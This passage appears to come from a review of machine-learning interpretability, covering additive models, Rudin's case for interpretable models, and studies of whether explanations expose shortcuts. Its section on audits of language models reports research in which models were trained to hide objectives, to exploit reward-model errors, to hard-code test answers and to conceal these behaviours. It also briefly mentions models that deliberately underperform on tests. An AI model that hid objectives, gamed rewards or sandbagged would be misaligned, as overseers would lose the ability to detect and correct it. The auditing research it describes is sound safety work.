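About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues analysed the same patients with a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p of death and β₀ is a constant. The function g converts the probability to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, as the sum can. Each f is a curve fitted to the data for one feature, and a reader can see on a graph how that feature raises or lowers the risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

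The average pneumonia patient has a risk of about 11 per cent, which corresponds to log odds of about −2.1. The curve for age adds 0.35 at age 86, and the curve for temperature adds at least 1 for a fever above 41.5°C. If every other contribution is zero, an 86-year-old with such a fever has log odds of at least −0.75, or a risk of at least 32 per cent.

A sum of separate curves cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The researchers therefore also used a version called GA²M, which adds terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features. A reader can view each of these terms as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The researchers also used the same methods to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home.

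| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models did best on pneumonia and about as well as the best black box on readmission. The table does not include the neural network from the 1990s, but if it beat logistic regression by 0.02, its AUC was about 0.86, very close to the GA²M's. Some of the GA²M's accuracy came from the shapes of its curves. When the researchers gave it the age bands and other ranges that medical experts had chosen for the original study, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

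The GA²M also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but the researchers could see this on the asthma graph and delete the term or redraw its graph. Other graphs showed that the model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, possibly for the same reason. The original project's researchers had not noticed either pattern. According to the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease, but no one was alerted because the rule learner had produced no rules about them.

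Editing the graph does not fully solve the problem. The records contain no asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home, so an expert who redraws the graph has to guess how high the risk should be. Other features, such as wheezing, may also reflect part of the same pattern. The researchers could see the misleading pattern in the readable model, but they needed medical knowledge to recognise that it was misleading and would need different data to correct it properly.

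### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Such an explanation can itself be wrong, so anyone looking for a fault has to check both the black box and the model used to explain it.

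Rudin also objects to DARPA's chart of the trade-off, which isn't based on real data. She argues that even if it were, it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides the case:

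1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error. The list is also less vulnerable to typing mistakes. If clerks enter each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, a form with 130 items has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The list needs only age, sex and prior offences, which reduces the chance to about 3 per cent.

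An algorithm called CORELS found the list from data by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. For example, a list of three rules with an error of 35 per cent scores 0.38, which is better than the 0.39 scored by a list of five rules with an error of 34 per cent. Finding the best list is difficult because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS eliminates most of them without trying them and solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

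COMPAS is an imperfect example of a black box, as Rudin acknowledges. Experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy or the extra questions, but it leaves open whether a neural network would predict better than three rules. On that question, Rudin relies on other studies, which found that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predict rearrest about equally well. Those findings don't establish that either kind of method is accurate enough to use in a bail decision.

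In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data.

Interpretability can even increase accuracy, a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The team improved its predictions much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

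Rudin admits that interpretable models take more work. Experts have to decide what makes a model readable in their field, and the fitting problems are harder to solve. Companies may also earn less from a model that customers can copy onto a card. Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could prohibit a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require the seller of a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. This would be useful even if the trade-off is real, because buyers would learn its size.

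### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation of why simple models often do so well relies on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest available:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here f* is the best model and ε is the extra error the user is willing to accept. Rudin argues that if the set contains many different models, at least one is probably simple enough to read. She suspects that such sets are often large, because quite different algorithms often get similar results on the same data.

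The argument that a simple model can be nearly as accurate as a complex one is strongest when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a person's true probability of rearrest is 0.55. Predicting rearrest is right 55 per cent of the time and predicting no rearrest 45 per cent of the time, so the worse prediction lowers expected accuracy by only 10 percentage points. For a true probability p, the loss is |2p − 1|. If a simple model disagrees with the best possible model on about a tenth of cases, and p is 0.55 in all of them, its overall accuracy is one percentage point lower. If p is 0.95, its accuracy is nine points lower. Rearrest and death from pneumonia depend heavily on things that no record contains, so a simple model loses little accuracy by disagreeing with the best one. The correct label for a clear photograph is almost certain, so nearly every such disagreement is an error.

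However, a large set of almost equally accurate models may not contain a readable one. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network that were almost equally accurate but behaved differently, and all of them were equally hard to read. Rudin presents the argument as a reason to expect that interpretable models often exist, not as a proof.

A large Rashomon set also makes the choice of model somewhat arbitrary. A small change in the data might replace one accurate rule list with another that uses different features and makes a different prediction about the same defendant. Rudin sees this as an opportunity because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a defendant detained on the basis of one list may object that an equally accurate list would have recommended release.

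### Comparisons on tabular data

Rudin's claim mainly concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column has a meaning, such as age or income. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. It recommends a complex model only if the gain is statistically significant and large enough to matter. A hospital with thousands of patients may care about a small gain. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a follow-up to the pneumonia study, still called for the highest possible predictive performance.

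The accuracy gap varies greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network for tabular data that is meant to be interpretable, and compares it with other models on seven datasets. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect model scores 1. XGBoost, a black box, combines the outputs of many decision trees.

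| Dataset | XGBoost | Ordinary neural network | XNNTab | Single decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.787 | 0.782 |
| CH | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.448 | 0.224 |
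| CA | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.358 |

XGBoost did best on six of the seven datasets. Logistic regression was within 0.04 of it on three but more than 0.4 behind on another three, so someone who tested only datasets like the first three could easily conclude there is no trade-off. XNNTab was within about 0.02 of XGBoost on every dataset except CO.

However, XNNTab is less transparent than a rule list. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An automated procedure then describes each feature in readable terms, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. If a description is only roughly right, the reader will understand the prediction only roughly.

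Other recent evidence also favours additive models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines, a widely used form of GA²M, are competitive with XGBoost and random forests, but the benchmark comes from the documentation of the software that provides them. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities and slightly ahead at sorting cases into two classes. The study included no black boxes, so it does not measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. It does show that the choice of interpretable method matters, since linear models related to logistic regression were among the weakest at predicting quantities. Comparing a black box with a weak interpretable model can make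 the loss of accuracy from interpretability look much larger than it is.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many features. Suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on. If every combination is equally common, knowing the positions of only one or two switches doesn't help predict failure, so a GA²M can only guess. A decision tree with eight branches would be right every time. If one readable model performs badly, a developer should therefore try another kind before turning to a black box.

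### Images, speech and language

In the pneumonia records, someone had already looked at the X-ray and recorded "lung infiltrate" and "chest mass" as yes or no. An additive model can use such findings, but it could not have produced them from the image, because the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing by itself and a mass can appear anywhere in the lung. Speech has a similar problem, since people say the same word at different speeds and pitches. In language, the effect of a word depends on many others. Adding up the contributions of separate words may be enough to sort film reviews into positive and negative, but not to answer a question about the plot.

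No model simple enough to read in full comes close to the accuracy of neural networks on raw data such as images. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, accepts that such data are different and that interpretability has to mean something else for them. In Rudin's view, a network can still follow a form of reasoning that people recognise, even if nobody can read all of its weights.

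Rudin's example is a prototype network that identifies birds. During training, it selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of it resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. The user sees each matching part beside its prototype. These similarities determine the answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

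But a neural network still computes the similarities. The user can see that it matched one bird's head to another's, but not whether it compared the shape, the colour or the lighting. Other designs make a network first detect concepts that people have named and then base its answer on them, and researchers have also tried this with language models. People can then follow the last step, from concepts to answer, but the network that detects the concepts is still a black box. Both kinds of design reduce how much of the computation people have to trust without being able to inspect it. For images and language, this is currently the most an interpretable model can offer without a large loss of accuracy.

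### Readable models that people cannot follow

Even on tabular data, a model that counts as interpretable may be too large for anyone to understand. Rudin suggests that people can handle only about seven items at once. The rule-based models in the pneumonia study had between 90 and 427 rules. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. A doctor could read any of the rules, such as the one about asthma, but could not tell from a single rule what the model would predict.

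The model that Caruana and colleagues built for hospital readmission had over 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms for each patient by how much they add to that patient's risk. For one patient with a 93 per cent predicted chance of readmission, the six largest contributions came from frequent earlier hospital stays and two medicines. Together they added about 1.5 to the log odds. The average patient's log odds were about −2.3 and this patient's were about +2.6, so the six terms account for less than a third of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that six terms cannot fully explain the prediction. A short summary of a readable model can be nearly as incomplete as a post-hoc explanation, but readers can check the summary against the remaining terms.

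Developers can keep models small, but this may reduce their accuracy. Billa and colleagues limited decision trees to six levels of questions, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Even a six-level tree can have 64 endpoints. Researchers who run benchmarks usually classify a model as interpretable by its type, without testing whether anyone understands it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that examined explainability separately from the type of model. The study found that there was no direct trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes.

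People can also understand a model fully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or faulty measurements, and that users should not treat them as causal or diagnostic thresholds without checking them against expert knowledge. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. They could read the curve exactly, but they could not rule out that the second jump was an artefact of the model.

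## Do explanations reveal faults that accuracy scores miss?

In the pneumonia study, a readable rule about asthma exposed a dangerous pattern that test scores had not shown. A black box has no readable rules, so finding a similar fault in one requires a post-hoc explanation or some other test. The best-known demonstrations are encouraging, but controlled experiments show that explanations are much better at confirming a suspected fault than at revealing one nobody has thought of.

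### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies with 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

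| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may come from looking at the photographs a second time, since no comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations. The students were also unusually likely to spot the shortcut. They knew that classifiers can learn shortcuts, snow is plainly not part of a wolf, and the two errors were a strong hint. If every wolf in the test had stood in snow and every husky on grass, the classifier would have made no errors, and the students would not have had that hint.

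Another of their experiments used people without such training. Two classifiers were trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, on a collection full of accidental clues such as authors' names. The first, trained on the original posts, scored 94.0 per cent on held-back posts but only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the same subjects. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many of the clues, scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages. A developer who went by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Crowd workers who saw which words each classifier had relied on, for six documents at a time, usually picked the better one. However, the workers could compare two classifiers, and a developer with a single model has no second one to make the odd words stand out.

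### The horse detector

In both experiments, the researchers knew about the fault before they began. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes faults that nobody had planted. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for models that get the right answers through a shortcut.

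The paper compares two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.60 and 80.45. (Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that do not, and a perfect score is 100.)

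Layer-wise relevance propagation produced completely different maps for the two classifiers. For one horse picture, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had a similar tag. When the researchers erased the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits are better evidence than the map because they show directly how the tag affected the output. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

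Nobody can study thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search.

1. They compute a relevance map for every picture of one kind of object.
2. They shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. A clustering algorithm groups maps that resemble each other.
4. A statistical measure indicates how many clearly separate groups there are, and a person inspects those few groups.

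This produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition in another, and on the tag in the last two, one made up of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

The procedure also found a fault in the neural network, which had looked like the sounder model. The network required square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty space by repeating the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. Changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

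This is good evidence that explanations can reveal faults nobody suspected. It doesn't show how often they do, because nobody knows how many other faults the two classifiers had. The tag and the filling were also relatively easy to find this way, because each occupied a definite part of the picture and so produced similar maps repeatedly. A shortcut such as image sharpness has no location for a map to highlight. A person still has to decide which groups are suspicious, which can require judgement because a hurdle, for example, is a reasonable clue that a horse is nearby but doesn't help to recognise a horse in a field.

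### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A saliency map can reveal a fault only if the map depends on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and recomputing the maps at each stage.

Simple gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing gradients back to the pixels, stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, failed in the same way.

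In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of those pictures.

After the network's top layers were randomized, the positive and negative values in the Integrated Gradients map no longer matched the original ones, but a person could still make out the photographed bird. The formula includes the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. A developer who judges a map by whether it outlines the right object could therefore approve a network that has learned nothing.

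*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map of almost any network may trace it. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test because it highlighted that object and its maps for a trained network looked different from those for a random one. The original test therefore can't rule out a method for every purpose. Passing it is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

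### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut by pasting every bird in the training set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the resulting network still gave the matching animal label 97 per cent of the time. All the explanation methods the team tested gave weight to the background.

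People made less use of this than one might expect. In the accompanying study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sold animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. They firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong, a clue that is missing when a model uses a shortcut and still predicts correctly.

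These maps came from pictures that contained the shortcut. A developer who has not thought of the shortcut may never look at such a picture, or may not know what to look for in it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on this problem. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as having learned the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes switched more than 85 per cent of the model's predictions to the associated class, and as sound if it switched less than 10 per cent.

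They compared maps by structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results below are for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
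| Sound model's map of a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model's and sound model's maps of an X-ray without the tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag if a developer suspects it and checks a tagged X-ray. The second shows that they also highlight it somewhat when the model ignores it, so they raise false alarms. The third row covers a developer who suspects nothing and looks at untagged X-rays. The faulty model's maps are then very similar to the sound model's with Guided Backpropagation but differ more with the other two methods, so the result is less bleak than the paper's conclusion suggests. But a developer normally has no sound model to compare against, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers were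 looking for it.

The negative conclusion is open to dispute. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. But even when an explanation contains a trace of the fault, a person may not be able to recognise it.

The 2022 experiment therefore included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. Only some were told that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture. Another saw scores for how much the prediction depended on concepts a person had defined in advance, and a third saw the most influential training examples. The table gives the median ratings.

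| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Maps and concept scores made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but they still gave it a 3, which is not a rejection. Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores gave it a 2. Concept scores can help in this way only if somebody has already thought of the shortcut and included it among the concepts. People who saw the training examples gave every model the same rating, so the examples did not help.

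Confirming a suspected fault is easier than discovering one because the developer already knows which pictures to examine and what to change in them. To discover a fault, the developer has to pick out a feature from everything else the model might be using and recognise that it has nothing to do with the task. Lapuschkin and colleagues succeeded because they used clustering for much of the search and the tags were present in the pictures they examined.

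In the examples so far, the developer was honest. Adebayo and colleagues note that feature attributions are easy to manipulate, and Bove and colleagues warn that a malicious practitioner could use a convenient explanation to justify unfair decisions. An auditor who sees only the explanations a company chooses to provide therefore learns little about whether its model is biased.

### Audits of language models

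Auditors of large language models also look for hidden objectives, which may affect answers on many unrelated subjects. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of whether people could find one. Developers train chatbots partly to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. They then trained it not to reveal this aim.

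Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it, and three found the hidden objective. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the model's internal activity into readable features. The researcher entered a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour, saw which features became active, and traced one of them to training documents about the reward models' mistakes. All three successful teams found these documents. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

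Anthropic then tried a simpler method, searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence. This found the documents equally well. But the autoencoder did better when the researchers started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. The search returned only other recipes, whereas the autoencoder showed active features related to reward models' mistakes. By switching these features on and off, the researchers established that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains its faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model on which others can test their techniques.

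People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. The agent investigated 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. All had been trained not to admit to their behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was correct.

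With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tools were black-box ones, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. In these, another AI model wrote many varied prompts to draw out what the model had been trained not to confess. For example, some prompts had the model continue raw text or write the user's next message, where that training was less effective. The three best tools of this kind raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent.

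Tools that read or alter internal activity helped less, and only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess. Altering the model's activity to make it more honest reduced the success rate across all models to 22.3 per cent, because the model often reported faults it did not have and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones.

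Internal tools helped a great deal in some cases. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. With each of two of the black-box tools, the agent found it in 15.

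The agent often failed even though a tool had given it relevant evidence. One model, for example, cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one, much as people with saliency maps could confirm a shortcut more easily than discover it. They expect that more capable agents may use the tools better. Questioning a model is not always sufficient, since in an earlier game they cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

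Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, examined when an auditor needs tools that inspect a model's internals. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on up to four of ten facts about a case. They also trained some copies to state their real rule and some to state a false one, and gave others no training in explaining themselves. An auditing system saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

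When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they did not, gradient methods improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders and two other popular techniques gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients indicate which facts affect the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflect which facts are in the input. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical language models, likewise found that black-box audits succeeded more often when a model tended to state its bias. Internal tools helped auditors find racial biases, but one of them made age biases harder to find.

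### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces inside a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore studied odd behaviour that arose without such training. For example, the language model Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a short function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 answers. The model had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

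The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in words. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with two other companies' models as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools.

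The tools' explanations usually included both the detail that the researchers had changed and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. When the change did alter the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's explanations included that link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the model, so it could not run the kind of test that Anthropic used on the chocolate recipe. In practice, a developer can change the prompt and count the answers. A full investigation of this kind cost about one to two dollars and needed no access to the model's internals.

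Another weakness of descriptions in words is that a false one can read as well as a true one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring model could pick out the true description of a model's internal activity. It chose the true description over descriptions of other activity in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four false claims, it chose correctly only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and got better results in tests such as detecting when a model had silently made something up. However, training the autoencoder for longer sometimes made it worse at these tests.

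### Why developers can benefit when users do not

A developer can test what an unreliable explanation suggests, as the researchers did when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Suppose a set of maps suggests ten possible shortcuts, of which two are real. The developer can test each one by editing some pictures, then dismiss the eight false alarms and correct the two real shortcuts before release. The false alarms take some time to test, but nobody acts on them. Finding no shortcuts is much less informative, because the methods can miss one as simple as a blurred background.

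Ribeiro and colleagues showed that even people without technical training can improve a model in this way. They gave crowd workers explanations from the worse of the two classifiers of posts about religion, and asked them to mark words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifier was much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. When the researchers used the better method of choosing which posts to show, the workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of these.

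Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to stop trying to win users' trust by explaining black boxes, but even they call explanation tools useful for debugging. When a developer uses an explanation to find and remove a shortcut the model has learned, the model becomes better for everyone who uses it, including people who never see an explanation.

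## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on a model?

Unlike developers, users usually cannot run tests to follow up on an explanation. To find out whether the explanation still helps users, researchers need to compare people who see it with people who see only the output, and to analyze correct and incorrect outputs separately.

Many early studies made a weaker comparison. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists experiments in which explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, on tasks from detecting fake hotel reviews to estimating house prices. In every one, the model alone would have done better than people with its help. In one of the hotel experiments, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the model 87 per cent, and people with the model's help 75 per cent. When the model is that much more accurate than people, they can raise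 their scores just by agreeing with it more often.

### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. About 1,000 of them had help from a model that computed a weighted sum of the apartment's features and accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in prices. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either all its numbers or only a black box. For all but one of the apartments, all the groups with a model saw the same prediction, so differences in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

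People who could see the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model's were better than theirs.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Half the participants could see this figure on the screen, and they corrected the price less than those who saw a black box. Both groups priced the apartment higher than people who had no model. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

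The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between the visible model and the black box practically disappeared. A simple check for unusual inputs could produce such a note for any model, because the note contained no information about the model itself.

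### Agreeing with right and wrong advice alike

Bansal and colleagues used models about as accurate as the participants, so that always agreeing with the model would not be the best policy. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were mostly positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The models were right on 84 per cent of the 50 reviews in each set and 65 per cent of the 20 logic questions.

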